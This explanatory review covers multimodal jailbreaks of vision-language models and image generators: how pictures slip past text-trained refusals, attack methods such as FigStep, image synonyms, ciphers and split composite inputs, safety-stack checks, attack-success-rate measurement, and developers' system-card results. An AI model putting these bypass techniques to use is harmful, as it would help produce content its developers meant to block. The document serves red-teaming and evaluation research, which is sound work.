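# Finding Multimodal Jailbreaks: Red Teaming Before and After Release

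## What a multimodal jailbreak is and how red teams look for one

A multimodal jailbreak is an input that uses an image, sound recording or video, with or without text, to make an AI model produce content its developer meant it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to owners of the first iPhones, who used it for getting around Apple's limits on the device. To jailbreak an AI model, an attacker searches for an input that the model's safety training does not cover, without changing the model itself.

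Most of the systems at issue are vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input and produce text. OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 in 2023 and published a system card for it. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety testing at release. Image generators and editors, which produce images, have a related problem.

### How a model reads a picture

A large language model does not work on letters. It cuts text into short pieces, or tokens, and turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. To make such a model accept pictures, developers usually attach two more parts, which D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, describe as a vision encoder and a projection module. The encoder typically divides the picture into a grid of small squares and computes a vector for each. The projection module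 converts those vectors into the format the language model works with. The resulting image tokens join the tokens of the user's typed question in one sequence, and the language model processes the lot together. In the first version of LLaVA, an open model from 2023 with a simple design, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels became 256 such tokens. (The makers of the big commercial models do not publish their designs, so how closely they follow this scheme is a guess.)

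A typed sentence and a photograph of the same sentence therefore reach the language model as quite different numbers, even if the model can read both. This matters because developers mostly use text to teach models when to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues explain that harmful examples combining pictures and words are much harder to collect, so most multimodal models inherit their safety behaviour from the language model inside them, with little extra training on images. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the resulting gap "mismatched generalization", meaning that the input lies outside what safety training covered but inside what general training taught the model to understand. NIST's examples are textual, such as Morse code, but a picture of a request also fits the description.

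Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, cite several studies in which VLMs went along with harmful requests more readily than the language models they were built from. The cause is less settled. Some of the researchers they review think the projection puts image tokens in a region where the language model's refusal mechanism does not trigger. D'Incà and colleagues found something slightly different when they measured how far pictures lay along a "refusal direction", which is a model's average internal activations on harmful text requests that it refused minus its average on harmless ones that it accepted. In Gemma 3, a small open model, harmful and harmless pictures both lay far along this direction, so it barely distinguished them, and it did little better in two other open models. Once the researchers subtracted the average activations that randomly coloured images produce,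 the harmful pictures separated from the harmless ones, so the information was present but had been obscured by something that all images share.

On both explanations, a refusal learned from text does not reliably carry over to images. These models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, though, and a commercial model with its own image safety training may well behave differently.

Refusals can also depend on the form of the answer. Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they asked for a written answer or for a point or box marking something in the image. Across five VLMs, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the request was for a point or box, depending on the subject area.

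### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the forms an attack takes

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, as when someone photographs a forbidden question and uploads it. People often confuse this with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads turn it against its user or operator. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page where a picture contains faint text with instructions to forward the user's email.

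NIST makes roughly this distinction, between direct attacks by the main user and indirect attacks by a third party who controls a document or a page. The terminology is still inconsistent. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post about an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, the programmer Simon Willison complained that the taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks" instead, but still uses "direct prompt injection" when discussing defences.

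The simplest multimodal jailbreak puts the harmful content in the image. The attacker may write the request as a picture of text, or may make pixel changes that disrupt the model's computation but are too small for a person to notice. Pixel attacks usually start from white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal weights, because the attacker calculates which change to each pixel pushes the answer towards compliance. An attacker with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, can instead try transfer, which means building the attack on an open model and then using it on a closed one. NIST treats transfer as a real route into closed systems for text attacks, but that doesn't establish whether it works for images.

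A composite input spreads a request over parts that each look harmless alone. For example, the operator of a cooking assistant might forbid recipes with peanuts. A user then uploads a photograph of a bowl of peanuts and asks for a biscuit recipe with "plenty of these". Neither the text nor the photograph breaks the rule by itself, so only a check that considers them together can detect the request for a forbidden recipe. Payload splitting is an older, text-only version of this trick, in which the attacker splits a sensitive request into pieces and has the model reassemble them.

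Lee and colleagues argue that a model can avoid composite harm only by inferring the hazard, because neither the text nor the image contains anything harmful on its own. In their example, which involves no attacker, a user who is very cold asks for the warmest spot to put both hands, and the picture shows a fire. A test set with cases like that measures a model's common sense as much as its resistance to attack.

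For image generators and editors, the forbidden content is the output image, such as a convincing fake of a real person. The attacker may supply text, a photograph to edit, or both, and can use either of the methods above to get the request accepted.

### Where a developer can stop a request

A developer can stop a harmful request with a filter on the input, the model's own refusal, or a filter on the output. The filters and monitors around the model make up its safety stack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a stack in which a language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it. If the request passes, a separate monitoring model, which reads both text and images, examines everything the user has supplied and can block generation. After generation, the monitor inspects the picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also lists a combined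 analysis of uploaded images and prompts, aimed at malicious edits.

OpenAI's card for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, describes a monitor "trained to reason about content policies". The newer card changes the phrase to "prompt intent and content policies". This may only be a change of wording, but intent is what a composite input hides. Video needs more checks of this kind, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists checks on prompts, output frames and audio transcripts.

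The protection that layered checks provide depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three checks each missed one attack in ten, independently of each other, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But NIST warns that detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard. In the worst case, all three checks miss the same attacks, and one in ten gets through.

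The meaning of a test result also depends on which layers the test includes. OpenAI runs some of its benchmarks on the model without system-level safeguards. A bad answer in those tests means the model itself failed to refuse, but a filter might still have caught the answer before it reached anyone.

### Who looks, and how they keep score

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The paper's working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation.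 Majumdar and colleagues think red teams now focus too much on the model and too little on the product and the people around it.

The definition is narrow in another way for jailbreaks, because many of the people who find them have no arrangement with the developer. Developers have their own staff test a model before release, and they bring in outsiders too. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists among its partners a red teaming network and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Contest entrants attack models for prizes. Independent researchers test models that are already public, and many practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing. Ordinary users also find bypasses, some on purpose and some by accident, and they outnumber any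 test team. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published figures generally give the share of *goals* achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is one harmful request on the tester's list. They also note that studies differ in what it takes for a goal to count as achieved.

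The same attack on the same model can have very different ASRs depending on how successes are counted. In an invented example, a red team tries each of 50 harmful requests 10 times, for a total of 500 attempts. Forty attempts, spread across 15 of the requests, get a harmful answer. The ASR per attempt is 40 out of 500, or 8%. Under a best-of-10 rule, which counts a request as a success if any of its ten attempts works, the ASR is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

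If a single attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and *k* at 392, the chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a published comparison of two text jailbreaks on the same model. One jailbreak scored 89% using the best of 392 answers to each request, while the other scored 31% using a single answer. They also ran a small Llama 2 model on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, at a very random sampling setting. After 50 tries each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, though with a different judge.

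The formula can't convert one published figure into the other, because requests differ in their chance of success and some never work. If all 50 requests in the invented example had carried the same 8% chance, ten tries would have succeeded on about 57% of them, but the team succeeded on 30%. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of the model's answers, the average single-try rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, while the best-of-49 rate rose because more requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one.

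Red teams also have to decide which answers count as harmful. When there are thousands to read, they often use a judge model, which makes mistakes. The expected measured success rate is the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second. False alarms distort the result more when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report about 6%, and most of those reported successes will be false alarms.

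The list of requests can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from one large jailbreak study and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Even a well-measured ASR applies only to the kind of prompts tested. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of the test prompts for one of its two Images 2.5 models would have led to the user seeing a forbidden picture. OpenAI designed those prompts to produce forbidden pictures, so the figure is not the share of everyday requests that go wrong. If one request in a million were of that kind (an invented share), 4 billion images a week would mean 4,000 attempts and about 44 successes.

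One clear, repeatable jailbreak is enough to show that a model can be jailbroken, so a red team that only wants to know that doesn't need this arithmetic. Showing how often the attack works takes other kinds of evidence. Developers' reports give rates at release, on tests the developers chose. Controlled experiments keep the request fixed and change only the medium, so they can show that the picture made the difference. Automated search shows what a program can find with a given budget, and human testers try ideas that nobody had programmed. Case reports describe bypasses that people found after release, usually without recording how many attempts failed first. When testers have tried hard and found nothing, any conclusion has to rest on statistical argument.

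## What developers test before release and what they report

By the time OpenAI opened GPT-4's image input to the public in September 2023, people had been finding text jailbreaks for ChatGPT for most of a year. OpenAI therefore had plenty of known attacks to start from, and much of the testing in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) consisted of turning text into pictures. (GPT-4V is GPT-4 with image input.)

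### Turning text attacks into pictures

OpenAI tested the model on screenshots of a large set of known text jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks typically led a model through a convoluted argument until it ignored its training. An attacker could now put some of that argument in an image, where a filter that searches typed text for signs of a jailbreak would miss it.

The other conversion replaced words with pictures, which OpenAI called image synonyms. For each harmful text request, GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases, and OpenAI replaced each with a picture from the web, such as a knife for the word "kill". Human reviewers then removed the poor substitutions. The result is a composite input, because the remaining words and the picture of a knife are each harmless alone.

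OpenAI used image synonyms to build both test prompts and training examples. After the training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI does not say how many requests it tested, or whether it built them the same way as the training examples. If it did, the 97.2% mostly measures how well the model learned that substitution, and the test doesn't cover requests hidden in other ways, such as in a diagram.

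OpenAI also added a filter for words inside images. Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts the text, and a moderation system scores it as it would score typed text. With its safeguards combined, OpenAI met an internal target of refusing 100% of a "text refusal dataset" presented as screenshots. The name suggests that the dataset contained plain forbidden questions, not the jailbreak screenshots. Plain questions in clear type are among the easiest content to extract from an image, and existing text filters can then handle them. If a photograph of a knife replaces the forbidden word, OCR has no word to extract for those filters to check.

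OpenAI said the screenshot test was meant to check whether images opened new routes to "known problems". This is a sensible first check, but a test made by converting text into screenshots can't include attacks that never had a text version. The screenshot test is the only entry under multimodal jailbreaks in OpenAI's list of evaluations, which doesn't include pixel attacks.

### What people found by using it

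More than a thousand alpha testers used GPT-4V over three months before its release. Be My AI, a tool that uses the model to describe photographs for blind and partially sighted people, had 16,000 test users by September, who asked for 25,000 descriptions a day.

But these testers wanted the product to work. One user of Be My AI reported that it had confidently described a menu item that did not exist, and many users asked for descriptions of faces. OpenAI sampled the alpha testers' traffic to learn how people used the model to identify strangers, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Early access on this scale is good at finding problems that people run into by accident, but it gives few of them a reason to attack the model.

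The deliberate attempts came from outside experts, and OpenAI thanks 25 testers by name. Most of the findings it published concern errors, stereotypes and bad medical advice, but one comes close to a multimodal jailbreak. The model usually refused when a tester named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote a song or poem praising certain hate figures or groups when the tester uploaded their picture without naming them. The picture was effectively an image synonym, and it worked on a subject that the 97.2% figure doesn't cover. OpenAI added refusals for some of the obvious cases and acknowledged that others remained.

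The experts also found that the model's advice could depend on the order of the pictures. When asked which state to move to based on several flags, it favoured whichever flag came first. OpenAI expected to discover "many more such vulnerabilities" once the model was widely used.

### How OpenAI runs an outside red team

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company sets up a testing campaign. Staff first decide what they don't know about the model and which attackers to worry about, then look for testers with relevant expertise. For GPT-4 they gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL-E 3 they cared more about misinformation and bias in pictures.

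Choosing which version of the system to give testers is harder. An early snapshot without safeguards helps them learn what the model can do, but some of their findings will be obsolete by launch. A later snapshot with filters is closer to the product, though it may still lack the detection and enforcement that follow a suspicious request. Only the released system fully matches what users get, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, so even a very good red team working before release tests something slightly different from the product.

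Testers with privileged access can find problems that outsiders could not. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from biology that did not involve images. On October 26, OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of its new model, including one with the surrounding biological filters switched off. That variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models had refused them with their filters off. The variants with full production safeguards refused every time, so an ordinary user would have seen nothing wrong. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13. The fix came in time for the model's public release on November 17, 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

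Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions. For known risks, OpenAI may specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the report. Nearly all the example testing areas that Ahmad and colleagues list are subjects such as law, medicine or self-harm. So whether anyone tests self-harm with a photograph depends on the campaign's instructions and on whether the tester thinks of it.

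Testers can automate attacks through an API, which lets software send prompts to the model, while the consumer app shows them what a user would see. OpenAI asks testers to record each prompt with its output, the category of harm, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. Ahmad and colleagues concede that this format will have to change as conversations get longer and involve more media.

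Some problems are found only because a person notices something odd. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, red teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to. A list of harmful requests would not have led them to this, because no request caused it. OpenAI then built an automatic check that compares the output with the voice the assistant is supposed to have.

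OpenAI tries to turn findings like this into tests that it can rerun cheaply on every new model. Ahmad and colleagues describe how it did so for DALL-E 3, after open-ended testing had found jailbreaks for sexual images and gaps around self-harm and misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and gave them to the language model that writes ChatGPT's requests to DALL-E 3. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether that model had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it into something acceptable.

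That test checks only the rewritten prompt, not the image. Testers of a DALL-E system had earlier got sexual images past its defences with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of something that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch, but this test could easily pass such a description. Repeatable tests are good for catching old vulnerabilities that have returned, but they are limited by what the people who supplied the seeds thought to try.

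Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. A campaign describes a system at one moment, and companies often change their systems after release. Running one takes a lot of money and staff time, and reading harmful material can hurt the people who do it. A newly discovered jailbreak is also dangerous if it leaks. They expect testing to get harder, because more robust models take more effort to break and more capable models give answers that only an expert can judge. A campaign of fixed size will therefore tend to find fewer flaws as models improve, even if just as many exist.

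### Reading the Images 2.0 results

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives much more numerical detail than the 2023 card, though it covers a model that draws pictures, not one that reads them. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images and ran them in instant mode, where the model draws right away, and in thinking mode, where it can first reason and search the web. The model produced so few forbidden images in thinking mode that OpenAI reran the same prompts until it had 6,944 images.

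An AI grader then decided which images broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements per image. For each one that did, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt check and the image check would each have stopped it.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden images the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
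| Forbidden images the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Forbidden images at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Forbidden images both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The last two rows look inconsistent because they have different denominators. The 99% counts every image that was harmless to begin with as a success. In thinking mode, 6,480 of the 6,944 images (93%) were harmless before either check was applied. The share of all images that are both forbidden and missed is the share that are forbidden times the share of those that the checks miss. This is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%, in instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.8%, in thinking mode.

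The two modes therefore reach nearly the same total in different ways. In thinking mode, the model draws fewer than a third as many forbidden images per attempt, but the checks miss about three times as large a share of them. The model draws fewer, OpenAI explains, because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one and draw that instead. OpenAI doesn't explain why the checks do worse. A plausible reason is that the model makes the blatant requests safe but not the subtle ones, which are also harder for the checks to catch. The drop in the share the prompt check catches, from 77% to 48%, would fit this explanation.

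The 99.2% depends on the mixture of prompts that OpenAI wrote. For prompts like those, about one in 120 leads to a forbidden image that is not blocked. The 99.2% would not apply if an attacker found a type of request that the thinking model never defuses. Every image would then be forbidden, and one in eight would get through if the checks performed as they did in the test. The real rate could be higher or lower, since the new requests could be easier or harder for the checks to recognise.

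The same counts partly show whether the layers of a safety stack miss the same attacks. If the two checks had failed independently in instant mode, they would both have missed about 20 of the 685 forbidden images. They both missed 27. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. The overlap beyond chance was therefore small on these prompts, and adding the prompt check to the image check helped nearly as much as it would have if their failures were independent. This is better than NIST's warning about shared blind spots might suggest, but nobody selected these prompts to fool both checks, as an attacker would.

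All these figures also depend on the grader's judgement of which images are forbidden. If the grader mistakes a forbidden image for an allowed one, the table counts it as safe, regardless of what the checks decide. Taking ten judgements from the same grader reduces random mistakes but does little about a type of image that it consistently misclassifies.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would draw instructions, such as an infographic, that could help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to help. OpenAI responded with a special policy for such images and tested its monitor on 772 of them. The card gives no rate for this test but describes the monitor's performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's text systems.

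### The same product, scored again

In September 2026 OpenAI released two newer models, Sunburst and Flare, as ChatGPT Images 2.5, and scored Images 2.0 again as a baseline. For Images 2.0, 1.64% of test prompts led to a forbidden image that a user would have seen, up from 0.87% in instant mode in April. The September percentages would all fit a set of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April. If so, the count rose from 27 to 51, which is too big a change to put down to chance alone. OpenAI gives no reason for the increase, but it may have changed the grader, the prompts or the safeguards in between.

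The comparison within the September card is more reliable because all three models went through the same test. Sunburst let through 1.09% and Flare 1.41%, both lower than the old product's 1.64%. But none of the differences in forbidden images shown is statistically significant by OpenAI's test, overall or in any category. OpenAI also cautions that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to a fixed set of prompts.

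The categories are often small. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but 2.56% would be one image in a set of 39 prompts, so the improvement may consist of a single image.

The results differ by category in a way the total doesn't show. On sexual content, Sunburst turned only about 10% of the prompts into safe images, and the safety stack blocked nearly all of the rest. The percentages fit 193 prompts, with 172 blocked and one forbidden image shown. On violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, most prompts gave safe images, but the stack missed about one in five of the remainder. The percentages there fit 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and seven let through. The true share missed may be higher, since OpenAI counts a blocked prompt as an unsafe image stopped even if the model never drew one. Seven cases give only a rough estimate, but the gap between the two categories is wide. Nudity is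 presumably easier for a monitor to recognise than a convincing fake document, where the harm depends on what someone means to do with it.

These cards have a large gap because they do not report results for multimodal jailbreaks separately. Users can upload photographs for the model to edit, which makes composite inputs possible. In its April card, OpenAI does not separate prompts with an uploaded image from text-only prompts. In the September card, OpenAI puts "jailbreak attempts" and "image-based requests" into an "Other" category, together with religious satire and compromising depictions of real people. OpenAI reports that 1.64% of the prompts in that category led to a forbidden image from Sunburst, but readers cannot tell how many of those prompts included a picture.

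These figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for the next version, Images 2.6, less than eight months after the card for 2.0.

### Image inputs in the cards for language models

Models that read images and answer in text have become far more capable since GPT-4V, and their system cards have grown to cover many other topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short "Vision" section describing tests of how often the model responded safely to forbidden requests that combined text and images. OpenAI had introduced these tests with an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

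Safe answers are a different measure from the refusals that OpenAI counted in 2023. A model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it, for instance by giving only general information. Comparing Astra's scores or the image generators' 99% with GPT-4V's 97.2% cannot show progress.

OpenAI tests jailbreaks separately and more aggressively. For its fixed test, it had attacker models write prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so that a good score would not merely reflect memorization of the training data. In another test, attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt the attacker was allowed. OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone.

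OpenAI doesn't say whether these jailbreak tests included images, or whether its image tests included an attacker who adapts. It may well do more than it describes, but if the published account is complete, it has run its toughest tests on text and used only a fixed set of requests to test images, where refusals seem less dependable.

Two OpenAI cards from the following month follow the same layout. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have a "Vision" section separate from the one on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which is for a general audience, lists the seven most important things to know about Astra's safety. The list includes resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injections but not image inputs.

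### How much weight the figures can carry

Developers can collect evidence that nobody else can about which parts of a system work. A ChatGPT user who sees a refusal can't tell which layer was responsible, and may not know whether the model drew a forbidden image first. OpenAI could let its model generate thousands of images, record what each check would have done, and count how often they overlapped. It could also give SecureBio a model with some of its protections removed.

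Tests that use prompts written to cause trouble overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. They can still understate what a determined attacker would achieve, because the attacker can learn from a failed attempt and try a different prompt, which a test with fixed prompts doesn't capture.

Because the 3,112 prompts behind the Images 2.0 figures are private, outsiders also can't judge how hard they are, identify badly chosen ones, or find out which ideas are missing. Chouldechova and colleagues found badly chosen prompts in a published jailbreak study because they could read them. In June 2026, two months after the Images 2.0 card came out, the security company Mindgard published a way round ChatGPT's image filters, as Malwarebytes reported. Readers can't tell from the card whether OpenAI had tried anything like it.

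System cards contain a fair amount of bad news, even though developers have an interest in good results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse during development and that the company had adjusted the models' refusals in response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such cards at length and is often scathing about OpenAI, gave it credit for saying so plainly, though he thought the problem was only partly fixed (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Anthropic reported in September that its model Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

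So the main worry is probably that developers will choose which tests to run and which results to report in their own interest, rather than that they will invent numbers. In April OpenAI published the 12.5% of forbidden images that both checks missed in thinking mode, beside the 99.2%. In its September card for Images 2.5, OpenAI gives a useful breakdown by type of harm, but no longer reports what each check caught or gives separate results for instant and thinking mode.

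## Experiments that hide a request in pictures or split it across inputs

To learn whether putting a request in a picture changes a model's answer, a researcher has to send the same request twice, once typed and once in a picture, and compare the answers. A developer's score on image prompts alone doesn't show this. Outside researchers have run such comparisons since 2023, mostly to test the hypothesis that safety training on text does not carry over to images. They have found many attacks that work, but their evidence for the hypothesis is more mixed than they suggest in their abstracts.

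### Words drawn as a picture

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, built an attack that takes almost no skill. They rewrote a forbidden question as the title of a list and made an image of it in black on white, above three empty numbered items. The typed message was harmless and only asked the model to fill in the list. Training a model to refuse typed requests does little to stop this attack, because the forbidden words reach the language model as image tokens.

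They tried this on six open models with 500 forbidden questions, making five attempts at each, and checked the answers by hand instead of using a judge model. On average, 82.5% of the questions got a harmful answer at least once, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed as plain text.

The gain varied a lot between models. One version of MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, used Llama 2, a language model with careful safety training, and its ASR rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. Another version used a language model with much weaker safety training, and its ASR rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%. The largest gain was on CogVLM, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but this is poor evidence about refusals because CogVLM handled questions without a picture badly and often replied that the image didn't mention the subject.

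Gong and colleagues ran a smaller test, with 50 questions and three of the models, that helps to isolate the picture's effect. When they typed out everything, including the words from the picture, the success rates were 60%, 30% and 0%. When they put the title and list in the picture, the rates were 92%, 90% and 82%. But when they drew the original question as a picture and typed a request to answer it, the rates were only 0%, 26% and 4%, no better overall than typing the question plainly (32%, 18% and 10%). FigStep needed both the picture, which kept the forbidden words out of the text, and the unfinished list, which gave the model something to complete.

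OpenAI's filter for words inside images should stop a picture like this, so Gong and colleagues made a variant for GPT-4V and its successor GPT-4o that cuts the picture into harmless pieces.

### Replacing, dividing or encoding the harmful words

MM-SafetyBench, which Liu and colleagues also published in 2023, replaces the harmful phrase with a related picture, which can be an AI-generated illustration, an image of the phrase as text, or both together. The method resembles OpenAI's image synonyms. A model that refuses only in response to particular typed words won't refuse these requests, even if the picture is quite explicit.

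Jailbreak in Pieces, from the same year, puts only the key harmful word or object in the picture and leaves a generic instruction in the text. Together they make a composite input. (The original attack also disguised the picture by optimising its pixels, which requires access to the model's image encoder.)

Multimodal linkage, an attack from 2024, hides the forbidden request in a code. The request appears only once the model has decoded it, when the model is already working on a task. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, a toolkit with 13 ready-made attacks, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe the method as combining data transformation with encryption and decryption. They put it in the same class as HIMRD, an attack that divides the harmful intent between image and text.

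Gong and colleagues compared three of these attacks on the MiniGPT-4 version with careful safety training, using 150 questions that had never worked when typed plainly. FigStep succeeded on 69% of them, MM-SafetyBench's pictures on 33%, and a simple version of Jailbreak in Pieces, with the harmful word in plain view, on 25%. When they added ten rewordings of the typed message, Jailbreak in Pieces rose to 61% and FigStep to 91%. Some of that increase comes from making more attempts, but it also suggests that the harmless-looking text matters a great deal. The comparison can't show how much better pictures work than text, because the researchers chose only questions that had failed as text.

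### Four attacks with typed controls

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran more careful comparisons in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, and designed four ways to convey them in pictures, each with a typed control.

The visual cipher uses two images. One is a legend that matches symbols to words, including some words the request doesn't need, and the other spells out the request in symbols. The model has to decode the request and then carry it out. In the typed control, nonsense words replace the symbols and everything else stays the same.

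The other three attacks start from a typed request with blanks in place of the harmful terms, and the pictures provide clues for filling them. In object replacement, a banana or some other harmless object replaces the dangerous one in a picture, and the rest of the scene shows what was replaced. Text replacement does the same with a word on a book cover, poster or sign. The control for both uses typed sentences with a harmless word in place of the harmful one. The last attack uses picture analogies to form a riddle whose answer is the forbidden concept, and its control describes such riddles in words.

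The six target models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open Chinese model. Three judge models classified each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance, and the majority decided. An attack succeeded on a request if any of five attempts got full compliance. For riddles, the researchers instead tried every combination of several candidate riddles and counted a success if any combination worked.

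The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, with the picture version first and the typed control second.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL 235B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 40.9 / 10.7 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 97.5 / 89.3 | 14.5 / 15.1 | 86.2 / 86.8 | 87.4 / 84.9 |
| Object replacement | 4.1 / 8.1 | 11.5 / 16.9 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 45.6 / 19.0 | 35.6 / 29.5 | 41.1 / 39.0 |
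| Text replacement | 12.9 / 8.1 | 14.4 / 16.9 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 48.6 / 19.0 | 51.5 / 29.5 | 58.1 / 39.0 |
| Riddle | 13.8 / 39.6 | 13.2 / 24.5 | 52.2 / 67.9 | 6.3 / not given | 29.6 / 51.6 | 38.4 / 62.3 |

The cipher result that Azulay and colleagues put in their abstract is for Claude Haiku 4.5. The percentages correspond to 65 successful requests with pictures and 17 with text, a difference far too big to be chance. The increase is concentrated in certain subjects. On cybercrime, 2 of 33 requests succeeded with text and 24 with pictures, while on misinformation 9 of 27 succeeded in both cases.

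In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, 41% of requests worked at least once in five attempts. On a single attempt, the success rates were 15.1% with pictures and 4.4% with text. The plain-language summary describes the attack, not quite accurately, as succeeding 41% of the time.

GPT-5.2 mostly resisted both forms of the cipher, which succeeded on 13 of 159 requests (8.2%) in one form and 9 (5.7%) in the other. A difference of four requests could easily be chance. Eleven of the 13 were about misinformation, and none were about chemical or biological weapons, harassment or illegal activities.

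The riddle results go against the hypothesis. Typed riddles did better than picture riddles on all five models with figures for both, usually by a wide margin. Over the whole table, the picture version did better in 11 of 23 comparisons, a much more even split than the cipher row for Claude would suggest.

The controls also vary in quality. The cipher control is close to ideal because only the medium changes. In the replacement experiment, a photograph of a banana in a suspicious place and a typed sentence with a substituted word give different clues, so a difference in results may come from the clues rather than the medium. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much weaker against the replacement pictures than against the replacement text, but the gap might be much smaller with a looser definition of success. The judges rated only 10% of its answers to the typed control as full compliance, and another 34%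 as partial compliance, which doesn't count as success.

### Misunderstandings and judging errors

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it misunderstands the input. Only a refusal is evidence of safety. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second success rate, which divides the number of successes by the number of answers in which the model did not misunderstand the input.

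Azulay and colleagues don't use that measure, but they published the breakdown needed to calculate it for some of their attacks. The table below covers all attempts, so the success rates are lower than the best-of-five figures above. It has no column for the few answers that were partial compliance.

| Model and attack | Refused | Misunderstood | Complied fully | Complied, leaving out misunderstandings |
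|---|---|---|---|---|
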